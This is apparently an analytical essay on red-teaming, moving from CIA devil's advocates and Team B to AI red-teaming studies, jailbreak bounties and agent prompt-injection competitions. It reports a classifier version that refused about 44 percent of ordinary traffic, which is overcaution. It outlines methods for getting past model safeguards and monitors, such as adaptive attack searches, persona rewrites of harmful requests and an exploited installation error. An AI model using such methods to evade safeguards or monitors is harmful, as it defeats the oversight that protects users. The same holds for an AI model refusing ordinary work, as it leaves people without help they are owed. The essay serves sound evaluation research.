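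The RAND papers also dealt with a different kind of question from most experiments. All the papers that used structured techniques concerned what intelligence analysts call mysteries, which depend on events that haven't happened yet, such as whether a government will survive. The analysis of competing hypotheses seems better suited to puzzles, which have a definite answer that someone could in principle discover, such as the range of a secret missile. It isn't surprising, then, that none of the papers used it, but this means the pilot can't settle the dispute over that technique.

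Timing explains some of the disagreement between the other two reviews. Coulthart drew on a random sample of more than 2,000 studies and concluded that moderate to strong evidence supported all three techniques in the table. He published a version of his evaluation as an article in 2017, before any of the experiments by Mandel, Dhami, Whitesmith and their colleagues. The 2023 review could take those experiments into account.

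Coulthart concluded that weighing evidence appears to matter more than looking for evidence against a hypothesis, and his experiment with 21 graduate students of intelligence also suggested this. A table that records only "consistent" or "inconsistent" gives a satellite photograph and a third-hand rumour the same weight. Looking for evidence against each hypothesis is the main idea behind the analysis of competing hypotheses, so someone could accept his conclusion and drop much of the method.

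In brainstorming studies, five people who work alone and then combine their lists come up with more ideas than five people talking in a room, even after researchers remove the duplicates. Coulthart likewise found that face-to-face collaboration reduces creativity. A red team could apply this by having members write down possible weaknesses before they meet, which would also bring their work closer to the independent searching that the coverage formula assumes.

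Nearly everyone Artner and colleagues interviewed mentioned that many analysts find structured techniques too time-consuming. Coulthart surveyed 80 analysts at one agency, and about one in three said they had never used the techniques. But analysts under more time pressure were not significantly less likely to use them. Use was linked to training and to whether analysts thought the techniques were valuable. This suggests that when analysts say they don't have time for the techniques, they may sometimes mean that the techniques aren't worth the time.

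Mandel and Tetlock argue in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* (2018) that an imperfect technique is probably not better than none, and that agencies are wrong to assume judgements made without these techniques must be intuitive and flawed. They want agencies to test techniques in rigorous experiments and then on the job, because a method that wins a forecasting tournament might fail in an office. The results for the analysis of competing hypotheses support them, since analysts who worked without the technique did at least as well as those who used it.

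Researchers have begun to give the same procedures to language models. *Before the Action* (2026), a benchmark for generating hypotheses, includes written versions of the analysis of competing hypotheses, assumption checks, brainstorming and several other techniques. Part of its evaluation compares two sets of hypotheses side by side. This tests the hypotheses a model generates, but a model that does well could still choose badly among them.

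### Challengers without authority

In an experiment, the researcher makes sure the group hears the devil's advocate, but in a real organisation the people being challenged may be able to decide whether to have an advocate, as the CIA's attempt to create one in the 1970s shows.

On 6 October 1973, the CIA judged in a bulletin that neither Israel nor its Arab neighbours seemed intent on starting a war. Egypt and Syria attacked Israel the same day. William Colby, who had become director of central intelligence a month earlier, concluded that the problem was poor interpretation more than missing facts, and he wanted the consensus to be challenged automatically. In January 1974, one of his staff played devil's advocate at a meeting of China analysts, and the staff had run three such trials by November.

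That month, the staff produced a study based largely on interviews with senior managers. Most opposed a formal devil's advocate and thought analysts should argue out their differences as they drafted a paper. Some worried that the role would push people to extreme positions, because everyone would know they were acting. One official asked what policymakers were supposed to do with a contrary view that nobody had grounds to accept. The staff listed options ranging from an occasional outside challenger to a large new office, and observed that managers preferred the ones least likely to have a real effect.

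Colby received a compromise proposal in February 1975. A senior officer would act as devil's advocate on papers that were unusually important, clearly controversial, or likely to do serious damage if wrong. George Carver, who supervised the officers responsible for major estimates, would appoint this person. Carver was one of the idea's harshest critics, and had written that it showed a lack of confidence in the analysts' professionalism. There is no record that Colby acted on the proposal.

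The managers may have been partly right. They anticipated Nemeth's experiments by more than two decades when they worried that devil's advocates would only be acting, and an early draft is easier to change in response to a challenge than a finished paper. Still, a devil's advocate whose appointment depends on a sceptical manager will probably get few assignments, and even fewer on the papers that manager cares about most.

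The agency took a different approach after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Two days later, the director, George Tenet, ordered a "red cell" to be set up to think unconventionally about the full range of issues, and it existed within days. The small unit was outside the main analytical offices and had Tenet's direct support, so it did not need the approval of the analysts it challenged. It is hard to say how often its challenges were right. Its reports were meant to provoke thought rather than to be authoritative assessments.

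### Team A and Team B

The best-known exercise with competing teams took place in 1976, and its challengers had plenty of authority. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers, had asked in August 1975 for a competing analysis of Soviet strategic weapons. William Colby, the CIA director, put the board off, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed. Three contests covered Soviet air defences, missile accuracy, and strategic objectives. The A Teams consisted of analysts already working on that year's official estimate. Bush and a committee of the board chose the B Teams.

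The B Teams on air defence and missile accuracy worked constructively and attracted little attention. The team on Soviet objectives, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, wrote a long attack on the analysts' work that presented the Soviet Union as a much greater threat than the analysts had. Someone soon leaked it, which angered Bush, and opponents of détente, the policy of easing tensions with the Soviet Union, used it to support their case. Heuer later wrote that the exercise reminded him of predictable failure and entrenched warfare between old adversaries.

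Team B's membership made its conclusion easy to predict. If ten experts estimated how many bombers a country would build, and their answers were evenly spaced from 100 to 1,000, the average would be 550. A panel of the three experts with the highest estimates would average 900, even if every member were honest and careful, and would probably conclude that the official estimate was far too low. In 2005, a presidential commission on the intelligence failures over Iraq recommended more contrarian analysis, but cited Team B as a flawed example because it had argued only for a harder line. A second outside team that thought the CIA was exaggerating the Soviet threat would have been just as contrarian.

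Pipes and other defenders of the exercise argued that the analysts had assumed foreign leaders think like American leaders, an error called mirror imaging. If everyone in an agency makes the same assumption, the agency needs outsiders who don't share it, and such outsiders are likely to have strong views. Nemeth's experiments give this defence some support, because Pipes's team believed what it was arguing. The two quieter B Teams show that competition doesn't have to turn into a feud. A 2009 US government handbook still recommended the technique.

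The three contests differed in subject as well as membership, so membership alone can't explain the problems with the third. Measurements can help settle a question about missile accuracy, but a question about another government's intentions leaves much more room for prior beliefs. An organiser who wants competing teams to assess intentions would do well to choose members with opposing views and tell readers how the teams were chosen. One of the CIA papers in RAND's sample, written almost four decades later, used a Team A/Team B debate about a country's political future but did not explain whether the two sides really disagreed or had only been asked to argue opposing positions.

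## Whose expertise changes what AI red-teaming finds

As with Team B, who is on an AI red team affects what it reports, because people differ in what they can get a model to say and in whether they notice that a reply is harmful. Developers and researchers have drawn mainly on four groups: crowdworkers, who do short paid jobs online; experienced attackers; domain experts such as doctors; and members of groups the model might harm.

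### Anthropic's crowdworkers

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an early exercise in which 324 American crowdworkers attacked language models built by the AI company Anthropic. Almost all of them came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, where they earned $7.50 to $9.50 for every five conversations. Anthropic asked them to make an AI assistant behave badly on topics of their choice. After each message, the assistant gave two replies and the worker picked the more harmful one. Workers rated their own success at the end of each conversation and reported succeeding about 35 percent of the time.

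Around 50 of the 324 red-teamers produced about 80 percent of the 38,961 attacks, or roughly 620 each, compared with fewer than 30 for each of the others. Ganguli and colleagues also estimated each worker's ability from the harmfulness scores that a program gave the model's replies, and found that some workers were especially effective. Neither the uneven output nor the variation in skill changed their main conclusions about which models were harder to attack. But a reader who sees only the total number of red-teamers will probably imagine a much wider search than the one that took place.

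The crowd also missed some kinds of attack. Ganguli and colleagues saw no attempts to obtain harmful code, even though the models had been trained on code as well as text, and they suggest that a crowd with more domain experts might have tried. Anthropic's own staff, testing informally, found successful types of attack that were missing from the crowd's data. This is some evidence that experienced attackers can elicit failures that a crowd doesn't, though the staff also knew the models far better than the crowd did.

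To check the workers' ratings, Anthropic had three reviewers rate each of 1,000 conversations. The reviewers often disagreed with the workers. When Ganguli and colleagues reduced the ratings to yes or no, agreement between the original worker and the reviewers was 0.49 as measured by kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If every judge calls 35 percent of conversations successful, two judges will agree 55 percent of the time by chance, and a kappa of 0.49 means they agree about 77 percent of the time. On the full five-point scale, kappa was only 0.32.

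Ganguli and colleagues were unsure whether crowdworkers knew enough to tell if a model's instructions for building a bomb or making methamphetamine would work. Anthropic used the workers' choices between pairs of replies to train the scoring program, then used that program to make its models safer. A harm that the workers failed to recognise was therefore likely to be missing from the safety training as well as the test results.

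Ganguli and colleagues suggested bringing in outside organisations with specialist knowledge, as OpenAI later did with the AI Security Institute. Software now carries out much of the attacking. Of the 228 exercises and methods that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, 190 were automated and 38 relied on people.

The EU's AI Act, China's rules on generative AI and the US government's AI Action Plan all now call for adversarial testing, according to *Persona Teaming* (Deng, Kim and colleagues, 2025). A developer could carry out such a test in good faith and still learn little if nobody on the team would recognise the harm being tested for.

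### What different attackers look for

Different groups of attackers choose very different topics when the choice is left to them. *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) compared samples from three red-teaming exercises: Anthropic's, a public contest at the DEF CON hacker conference in 2023, and the paper's own exercise at Google DeepMind, also called STAR. It also included a fourth sample, of conversations in which real users had flagged a chatbot's behaviour as undesirable. A program sorted the nearly 15,000 conversations into twenty groups by content, and the researchers named each group. The table shows some of these groups as a percentage of each sample, with closely related ones combined.

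| Theme | Crowdworkers (Anthropic) | DEF CON contest | STAR | Flagged by real users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with malicious acts | 21.2 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Passwords, personal and financial data | 3.5 | 25.0 | 0.4 | 3.4 |
| Race and gender bias | 5.7 | 3.2 | 41.7 | 3.8 |
| Medicine and wellness | 3.7 | 3.8 | 14.2 | 3.9 |
| Advice and recommendations | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 30.1 |
| Software and image analysis | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 13.5 |

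The attackers' backgrounds are one possible explanation for the differences, since people at a hacker conference might well think of passwords first. But the exercises also used different models and instructions. Instructions clearly explain the STAR column, because the organisers told many testers to attack a particular race or gender. Weidinger and colleagues conclude that open-ended instructions don't produce broader coverage than specific ones. Testers who are free to attack anything tend to return to what they know or what has already worked.

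Advice and recommendations, the most common subject of users' complaints, made up 30 percent of the flagged conversations but no more than 1.3 percent of those in any of the three red-team exercises. Many of these complaints may have been about useless answers rather than dangerous ones, and the program may have sorted some conversations by writing style rather than subject. Even so, the red teams rarely asked for advice, which is one of the most ordinary uses of a chatbot. A developer could add a few testers who use the model for their own work and report whatever goes wrong.

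### Getting a reply and judging it

Because obtaining a harmful reply and recognising one are separate skills, a weakness in one can hide a strength in the other.

In an invented example, crowdworkers and experienced attackers each make 100 attempts to get dangerous advice from a medical chatbot. The crowdworkers get 10 harmful replies and the experienced attackers get 30. A judge with no medical training recognises 40 percent of the harmful replies and wrongly flags 10 percent of the harmless ones, while a doctor recognises 90 percent and wrongly flags 2 percent.

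| Attackers | Harmful replies obtained | Replies the untrained judge flags | Replies the doctor flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 10 | 13, of which 4 are harmful | 11, of which 9 are harmful |
| Experienced attackers | 30 | 19, of which 12 are harmful | 28, of which 27 are harmful |

The experienced attackers are three times as good as the crowdworkers, but they seem only about one and a half times as good with the untrained judge. When a doctor judges the crowdworkers' results instead, their total falls from 13 to 11 but includes more than twice as many real failures. A developer who saw only the totals might conclude that hiring the doctor was a mistake.

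A researcher would have to vary the attackers and the judges independently to measure their skills separately. Most AI red-teaming studies vary both at once or neither.

### Clinicians

*Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior* (Chang, Farah and colleagues, 2025) describes a study at Stanford in which 80 people, including clinicians, medical and engineering students, and technical professionals, worked in teams to test ChatGPT on medical tasks. The teams wrote 376 questions and put them to three versions of ChatGPT. The researchers later tried the same questions on a fourth model, GPT-4o. Six reviewers with medical training re-examined the results.

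Of the 1,504 replies, 20.1 percent were inappropriate. The rate ranged from 16.5 percent for GPT-4 to 25.8 percent for the older GPT-3.5. All four models are now well out of date. About half of the inappropriate replies contained factual errors, and a third showed bias against a group of people.

People without medical training could have spotted some of the errors. When asked for the due date of a patient whose last period began on 1 September, GPT-3.5 correctly said to add 280 days but then gave 30 November, less than three months later. Other errors were much harder to spot. One model answered that a woman with chest pain could not be having a certain type of heart attack because her heart trace lacked the usual sign. That answer would have looked careful and correct to most people, but a reviewer pointed out that the sign can take hours to appear, so a later trace might show it.

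Chang and colleagues found that inappropriate replies tended to be subtle and slow to check. For example, a model could cite a real paper, with real authors and a real journal, that had nothing to do with the claim. Checking this takes time as well as knowledge, so a doctor with two minutes per reply might miss errors that a student who checked patiently would catch.

The clinicians' knowledge probably also helped in writing the questions. Many were realistic requests, such as summarising a patient's notes, with the abbreviations and clutter of a real hospital record. In one case, the notes listed a caesarean section among the patient's past operations, and the model stated that she had never been pregnant. Writing a test that hides the information this way takes some familiarity with medical notes, though almost anyone could see the mistake once shown the two lines.

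Clinicians and technical people worked together, so the results can't show what either group contributed. Every team included clinicians, so nobody knows how many of the 303 inappropriate replies a team without them would have found. Chang and colleagues have published their questions and the models' replies, so a researcher could answer part of this question fairly easily by asking people without medical training to judge the same replies and counting the inappropriate ones they miss.

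The exercise also shows why a developer may need experts more than once. For 81 of the 376 questions, GPT-3.5 gave an acceptable reply but at least one of the newer models did not. A program can run the old questions on a new model in minutes, but someone with medical knowledge still has to check the answers.

Mixed teams have appeared elsewhere in medicine. *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI*, a review of ways to reduce factual errors, found red-teaming in seven of the studies it covered. It describes an approach that combined clinicians with computer scientists and bioethicists, and says this mixture made the search more complete. That is plausible, since the members would overlook different problems, but showing it would require comparing the team with a single-profession team of the same size.

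### Members of the group under attack

STAR came closer to measuring the two skills separately. Its 225 attackers held 8,360 conversations with a chatbot, and 286 people judged those conversations. Many participants did both jobs, but never on the same conversation. All participants lived in the United States. Judging took 1,622 hours and attacking took 1,614, so an organiser who budgets only for attackers may leave out half the work.

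Medical professionals judged conversations about medicine, and fact-checkers judged those about public affairs. For hate speech and stereotypes, Weidinger and colleagues treated personal experience as expertise. When they told an attacker to make the chatbot insult or stereotype a particular group, such as Black women, they normally chose judges from that group, though they also had outsiders judge some conversations. They assigned about half of these attacks to members of the target group and the rest to other people.

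| Measure | Members of the group | Outsiders | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges who said the chatbot broke the hate-speech rule | 50% | 41% | below 0.01 |
| Judges who said it broke the stereotypes rule | 44% | 41% | 0.37 |
| Attacks that broke the assigned rule | 26% | 29% | 0.30 |
| Attacks that broke any rule | 41% | 35% | 0.10 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if there were no real difference. The only clear result is that group members flagged more hate speech than outsiders did. There is no good evidence that they were better at producing attacks. They may have been somewhat better, since they led by 6 percentage points in breaking any rule and a larger study might have confirmed that gap. But outsiders did slightly better at breaking the specific rule participants were targeting.

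The overall gap between the two kinds of judge is uncertain because the table and the text give different figures for outsiders. For both rules together, the main results table lists 45 percent for members of the group and 39 percent for outsiders, but the text lists 30 percent for outsiders. The 39 percent is also lower than the outsiders' figure for either rule alone, which is odd for a combined rate.

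Members of the group were stricter than outsiders and also objected to different things. They were more likely to object when the chatbot referred to the group indirectly or used a stereotype that sounded like a compliment. Outsiders were more likely to object when the chatbot failed to challenge a user's offensive statement. Outsiders also seemed more willing to excuse a reply that included a refusal or a disclaimer. A panel of only outsiders would therefore report fewer failures and a different mix of them.

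It is harder to say which judges were right. A toxicologist can check whether a dose is lethal, but no equivalent test exists for whether a joke is hateful. The higher rate among members of the group shows that they were more sensitive, but an objector could say they were too sensitive. Weidinger and colleagues reply that members know more, because they have heard the slurs and coded insults before, and that the people a remark targets have a better claim to decide whether it is offensive. The second reply doesn't depend on members being more accurate, so it could hold even if the first is wrong.

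Either argument is a reason not to settle disagreements by majority vote. If a group makes up 10 percent of the population, its members will hold a majority on fewer than 3 percent of three-person panels chosen at random. The other panels will pass a remark that only the group's members recognise as an insult.

STAR handled disagreement by asking judges to explain their ratings. When two judges were at least two steps apart on a four-point scale, a third person read both explanations and added another rating. STAR kept all three ratings. Many of the disputes were about the rules, such as whether a story in which characters suffer discrimination "promotes" it. A clearer rule might settle that question, but matching judges more carefully to the target group would not.

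Weidinger and colleagues warn that STAR's detailed instructions may make it harder for specialists to use their expertise, because the organiser has already chosen the rule, the target and the situation. They suggest giving specialists the instructions as a starting point.

### Red-teaming by targets of stereotyping

Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at what red-teaming is like for people who test a model for prejudice against their own group. For *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, they recruited 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside Seoul. Koreans have a derogatory word for these universities, *jibangdae*, and people who attended them often face prejudice when they look for work or a partner. The participants tried to make commercial chatbots, usually ChatGPT, express this prejudice.

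After 20 minutes of training, each participant had a 45-minute session, though one asked to stop ten minutes early. Participants rated 52 of their 82 attempts (63 percent) as successful, 16 as failed and 14 as ambiguous. Many struggled at first but improved quickly after their first success, often by drawing on discrimination they had experienced or seen. Fourteen of the 20 said 45 minutes was too short.

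The participants found the work demanding. On a standard workload questionnaire scored from 1 to 10, they gave an average of 8.4 for effort, 7.0 for mental demand and 5.8 for frustration. Their distress and negative feelings rose sharply during the task. They also became more conscious of stigma and thought less of their group's standing, but their opinion of themselves as individuals didn't measurably change.

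Five participants reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support. Their reactions included a pounding heart, shame, and a fear that their future might not go well. One participant explained that the chatbot seemed to speak for all of society because it had learned from what everyone writes. That may make its insults harder to dismiss than a stranger's. The researchers had already excluded seven applicants whose answers to a trauma questionnaire suggested they were at particular risk.

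Most participants still viewed the experience positively and were willing to do it again. Several felt they had turned something painful into useful work, or had become more careful about trusting AI. One said succeeding made them feel proud as well as hurt. The chatbot's refusals could be comforting, even though they counted as failures.

Participants targeted by a stereotype sometimes found it harder to judge replies about it. When a chatbot supported a prejudice with statistics, some wondered whether it was right, and many tried to set their discomfort aside and rate the reply as safe. Others rated a reply as harmful if it described discrimination accurately but treated it as unavoidable. Personal experience may help someone notice a subtle insult but also make it harder to decide whether a painful statement breaks a rule.

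Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the study had no comparison group. People who went to university in Seoul might have judged the same replies differently. They might also have succeeded just as often, particularly since all the participants could use ready-made attack templates. The 63 percent success rate therefore can't show that being a target of the stereotype helps. It also can't be compared with the 35 percent that Anthropic's crowdworkers reported, because the models, tasks and definitions of success were different.

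The emotional results have the same limitation. Reading 45 minutes of abuse might upset anyone, and some of the rise in distress may have come from working hard at an unfamiliar task. Anthropic's crowdworkers mostly enjoyed their work and reported few negative emotions, but they could choose topics they felt comfortable with, and the two studies measured emotions differently. The comparison is therefore only weak evidence that abuse about people's own group caused the distress. A better test would randomly assign people to try to elicit abuse about their own group or another one. A follow-up some weeks later would show whether the distress lasted.

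Until someone runs that test, STAR's results suggest a cautious way to divide the work. If members of a group are better at recognising hate speech but not clearly better at eliciting it, an organiser could ask them to judge the replies and have other people carry out the attacks. Group members would still read unpleasant material, but they wouldn't spend an hour trying to elicit insults against themselves. Some of Kim's participants found attacking especially hard, including one whose attacks all failed and who felt ashamed of having tried. Others valued the chance to attack, so the organiser should probably let people choose.

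### Simulated personas

A cheaper option is to have a language model imitate these people. Deng and colleagues tested this with an automated system that repeatedly rewrites harmful requests to find versions that get past a model's safeguards. They had it rewrite the requests as a particular character would, either a specialist, such as a political strategist, or an ordinary user, such as a yoga instructor or a stay-at-home mother.

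The system made 2,000 attempts under each set of conditions. Without a character, 11 percent succeeded. With characters that the researchers wrote by hand, the rate was 13 percent for each of the two ordinary users, and 18 and 28 percent for the two specialists. When the system invented a new character to suit each request, the rate was 15 percent with ordinary users and 23 percent with specialists. The invented ordinary users produced the most varied wording.

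The increase from 11 to 13 percent could easily be luck, because many attempts were variations on the same requests. The larger increases look real, but they don't show that the system had acquired a specialist's knowledge. Deng and colleagues think the most successful character did well partly because it pushed requests towards a style of attack already known to work. If so, a short instruction to use that style might have helped as much.

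The characters could be stereotypical, and Deng and colleagues state that they did not design them to reproduce what real people with those backgrounds would do. They also did not compare the characters with human red-teamers. A language model simulates a yoga instructor using what other people have written, whereas the Korean participants drew on their own experiences, such as a tutor's difficulty finding work because of the university he attended. A model might invent a similar scene, but the developer would have to ask someone who had lived through one to know whether it was realistic.

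Personas also don't help with recognising harmful answers. In this experiment, the same model, GPT-4o, rewrote the requests, answered them and decided which answers were harmful. If it couldn't recognise a certain kind of insult, it would be unlikely to try to elicit it, avoid producing it or flag it, and the test would report no failures of that kind. Deng and colleagues recommend having people check the model's judgements of harm. They also suggest that human red-teamers could supply real examples from their own experience for the system to vary, which would let a few people guide a much larger search.

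## How effort, incentives and instructions change AI red-teaming results

The same people can get very different results from a model depending on how long they try, what they earn if they succeed, and what the organiser asks them to find. Researchers have rarely varied just one of these at a time. Most of the evidence comes from competitions and bounty programmes, whose organisers mainly wanted to find failures and changed whatever seemed likely to help.

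### Fixed tests and adaptive attackers

A safeguard can look stronger than it is when testers only run a list of attacks that worked on earlier models, which takes little effort. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates close to zero. Adaptive attackers, who change their approach in response to the defence, succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them.

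Some of these attackers were people in an online competition, where over 500 participants competed for $20,000 in prizes. They took on 40 challenges involving AI agents, which are models that can act for a user, for example by sending emails. Participants tried to make the agent do something its user hadn't asked for, and could see what it did after each attempt before planning the next. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while a fixed set of test inputs succeeded in none. A developer who relied on the fixed test would have reported perfect scores for defences that people could beat.

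The competition's results are good evidence that fixed tests miss a lot, but they don't show which of the competitors' advantages mattered most. There were hundreds of competitors for one fixed test, and they had many more tries and could win money. Their number alone could explain much of the result, because someone in a group of hundreds will probably succeed even if each person's chance is small. Skill could also explain it, since a few excellent competitors may have beaten most of the scenarios. To measure the effect of the prizes, the organisers would have had to offer them to only a random subset of competitors.

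Automated attacks give cleaner evidence that adapting helps, because teamwork and prizes can't affect the results. Nasr and colleagues ran an automated search in which a language model rewrote attacks using feedback from earlier ones. They tested it on 32 combinations of model and defence, including models with no added defence. A fixed attack succeeded in between 0 and 35 percent of test cases, depending on the combination, while the search succeeded in between 47 and 100 percent. Persistence may explain part of the gap, because the search could make up to 800 attempts at each case. Against GPT-5 Mini with no added defence, its successes took a median of 58 attempts.

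Fixed inputs can also work very well when they are fresh. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), by the company Gray Swan AI and the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a public competition whose organisers saved 4,700 of the best attacks and replayed them on 19 models. Most models, including two that had not been in the competition, failed in nearly all the scenarios within 10 to 100 tries each. A fixed list becomes less useful over time because developers can train their models to resist the attacks on it, while real attackers move on to others.

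### Trying harder and succeeding less

Few studies record how hard people tried, but *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) does. Their team at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5-Mini to follow its most important instructions, such as a company's rule never to reveal a certain password, even when a user tries to override them. The team recruited 127 remote workers in the United States to attack the original model, the trained model, and the trained model with a monitor that checked its replies. The workers had varied backgrounds, and about half had bachelor's degrees.

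Each worker was supposed to attack ten combinations of system and task type, refining the attack after each attempt. In the table, "task" means one worker's attack on one combination.

| System | Tasks | Average attempts per task | Tasks that succeeded | Success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 271 | 33 | 36.2% | 1.5% |
| Trained model | 265 | 52 | 11.7% | 0.4% |
| Trained model with monitor | 268 | 43 | 7.1% | 0.2% |

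People made more attempts against the trained model but succeeded about a third as often. The lower success rate is hard to explain unless the training worked, because people did not give up sooner.

Some of the extra attempts arise because people who succeed can stop, while people who keep failing carry on until they give up. A harder target therefore produces more attempts even if nobody is more determined. To estimate the size of this effect, suppose every attempt at a given system has the same chance of working, and everyone stops after succeeding or reaching a fixed limit. The original model's results fit a limit of about 41 attempts. With the same limit, people would average about 38 attempts against the trained model and 39 against the version with a monitor. The actual averages were 52 and 43, so people do seem to have persisted for longer, especially against the trained model on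 its own.

The pay scheme may explain this. On top of base pay, Guo and colleagues offered a bounty for each combination, worth $30 per assigned worker and split among those who succeeded. Most combinations had 17 workers, so the bounty was $510. If six succeed, roughly the rate for the original model, each gets $85. If only two succeed, each gets $255. The scheme therefore pays more for beating a harder system, as long as workers can guess which systems are hard. It also discourages workers from sharing successful attacks. Such sharing would have made individuals look more capable than they were.

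The design was sensible for testing a model, but it can't show how hard people would have tried for a flat fee. Testers paid by the hour may not respond to a strong defence by making more attempts. In the attacker–defender contest, people tended to invest when the defence looked weak.

The benefit of the monitor is less certain than the benefit of the training. The percentages correspond to 31 successes without the monitor and 19 with it. If the two systems were equally strong, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 7 percent of the time. Workers also made fewer attempts when the monitor was present, so reduced effort may explain some of the drop.

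The table covers 804 tasks, but 127 people with ten tasks each would have produced 1,270. If people abandoned the missing tasks, the success rates could be too high. The three systems have similar numbers of tasks, though, so this probably doesn't affect the comparison between them much.

### What prizes reward

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes a much larger competition. Over a month in spring 2025, nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to make 22 models break their rules in 44 scenarios, and more than 62,000 attempts succeeded. The success rate depends on what is counted. About 3.4 percent of attempts worked, but the paper reports 12.7 percent because it divides successes by user sessions. The share of models that failed was 100 percent, since every model failed repeatedly on every kind of behaviour tested.

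The organisers offered $171,800 in prizes, with separate rewards for the number of successes, for speed, and for being the first to break a model. A competitor rewarded for the number of successes has reason to find one reliable attack and reuse it wherever it works, while one rewarded for being first has to break a model or scenario that nobody else has broken. A developer who wants coverage should care more about attacks on these unbroken models and scenarios. The total of 62,000 successes doesn't measure how many different weaknesses the competitors found.

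Nasr and colleagues paid $200 for the shortest successful attack on each challenge. Shorter attacks also earned higher overall scores, and the top scorer won $8,000. This gave people who had already succeeded a reason to keep submitting, which produced a wider range of attacks but makes the success rate per attempt hard to interpret. In one scenario, adding a defence appeared to raise the success rate for four of the six model settings tested, including from 29 to 44 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The defence might have made attacks easier, but more skilled people may have attempted the defended version, or participants may have practised on the undefended version first.

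Practice may also have distorted comparisons between models in the larger competition. The organisers added OpenAI's o3 late and warn that this may have inflated the measured success rate of attacks against it. By then, competitors had spent weeks attacking other models, and many attacks that worked on one model also worked on others. Organisers could reduce this problem by giving each competitor the models in a random order.

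### Thousands of hours against one kind of safeguard

Anthropic has run bounty programmes to test its classifiers, which check conversations with a chatbot and block dangerous ones. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe an early version in *Constitutional Classifiers*. They offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that would get the chatbot to answer all ten of their questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give.

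Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants, including academics, experienced red-teamers and motivated beginners. Only about 183 became active, by the fairly low standard of at least 15 messages and three blocks. They submitted 113 reports. Nine answered more than six of the ten questions, and none answered all ten.

Sharma and colleagues estimate that the participants worked 4,720 hours, or about 26 hours per active person. They counted the periods when each person was using the system, then adjusted the total using self-reported hours from surveys. The 90 percent confidence interval is 3,242 to 7,417 hours, and the authors warn that self-reports may have made the estimate too high. Anthropic paid $95,000 in total, or roughly $13 to $29 an hour across that range. Since the bounties depended on results, many people presumably earned far less.

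Participants found no universal jailbreak despite the hours they spent, but this is less impressive than it seems because the version they tested refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic, and hardly anyone would want to use a chatbot that cautious. Participants also had no financial reason to improve an answer once it reached half the detail. They were rewarded for satisfying the grading software, so the most successful reports mainly exploited how it awarded points.

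One report appeared to contain answers to every question, but Anthropic traced this to an error in how it had installed the classifiers. It was reasonable to leave the report out of a study of the classifiers themselves, but a real attacker could still have exploited the error.

Only four reports included an adequate answer to the hardest question, compared with more than 30 for the easiest. If Anthropic had chosen ten questions as easy as that one, the same people might have found a universal jailbreak in the same hours.

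### More attempts, few failures

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared four versions of the system, each with its own bounty campaign. The campaigns used eight questions, and the paper defined a high-risk vulnerability as an attack that got adequate answers to more than five. The last column counts attacks that got adequate answers to all eight.

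| Version | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 attempts | Answered all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 4 |
| Second version | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Third version | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

Cunningham and colleagues describe the final version as the most robust. It may be, but one failure is very little evidence. If the final version had been as weak as the older design, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12 percent of the time. If it had been only as strong as the third version, one or none would have turned up about half the time. These calculations treat attempts as independent, but one talented person can account for several discoveries, which makes the comparison even less certain.

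The same problem affects the finding that nobody got the final version to answer all eight questions. If such attacks were as frequent as they were against the older design, a campaign of this size would still have produced none about a third of the time. The final version does have a large practical advantage over the 2025 prototype, because it refused only 0.05 percent of ordinary traffic during a month-long trial.

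The rules also changed between campaigns. For the third and final versions, Anthropic raised the maximum reward to $35,000, paid more for universal jailbreaks, and paid less for attacks that answered fewer questions. It replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants the old ones for practice, along with the grading criteria. Some of these changes would help attackers. But cutting the reward for partial success could discourage people from submitting an attack that answered six questions, which would lower the count of high-risk vulnerabilities without making the system safer.

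The results for the third version are the best evidence here that skill matters. Bounty participants made 569,000 attempts without finding an attack that got answers to all eight questions. Experts working outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, using automated tools and what Cunningham and colleagues describe as substantial effort. The footnote that reports this does not give the number of experts or their hours, so it is unclear whether they were more efficient than the crowd or just worked longer. Their tools may also explain much of their success. Still, a developer who had only the bounty results would have been too optimistic about this version's resistance to jailbreaks.

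The time participants needed is useful for planning tests. By their own accounts, the four attacks that got answers to every question on the older design took an average of 27 hours to develop, and the one against the second version took 100. The only high-risk vulnerability in the final version took 30 hours to find. A tester with one working day might well have found nothing in any of these systems. The AI Security Institute's report of a 40-fold difference in expert effort also suggests that an amount of testing time that once seemed generous can quickly become inadequate.

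### Which exercises can be compared

The table puts the main exercises side by side. For Cunningham and colleagues, it shows only the final version.

| Exercise | People | Time or attempts | Pay | Access | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues | Over 500 | No total given | $20,000 in prizes | Could watch the agent after each attempt | At least one success in every scenario |
| *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* | Nearly 2,000 | One month, 1.8 million attempts | $171,800 in prizes | Immediate feedback, models' names hidden | All 22 models failed repeatedly |
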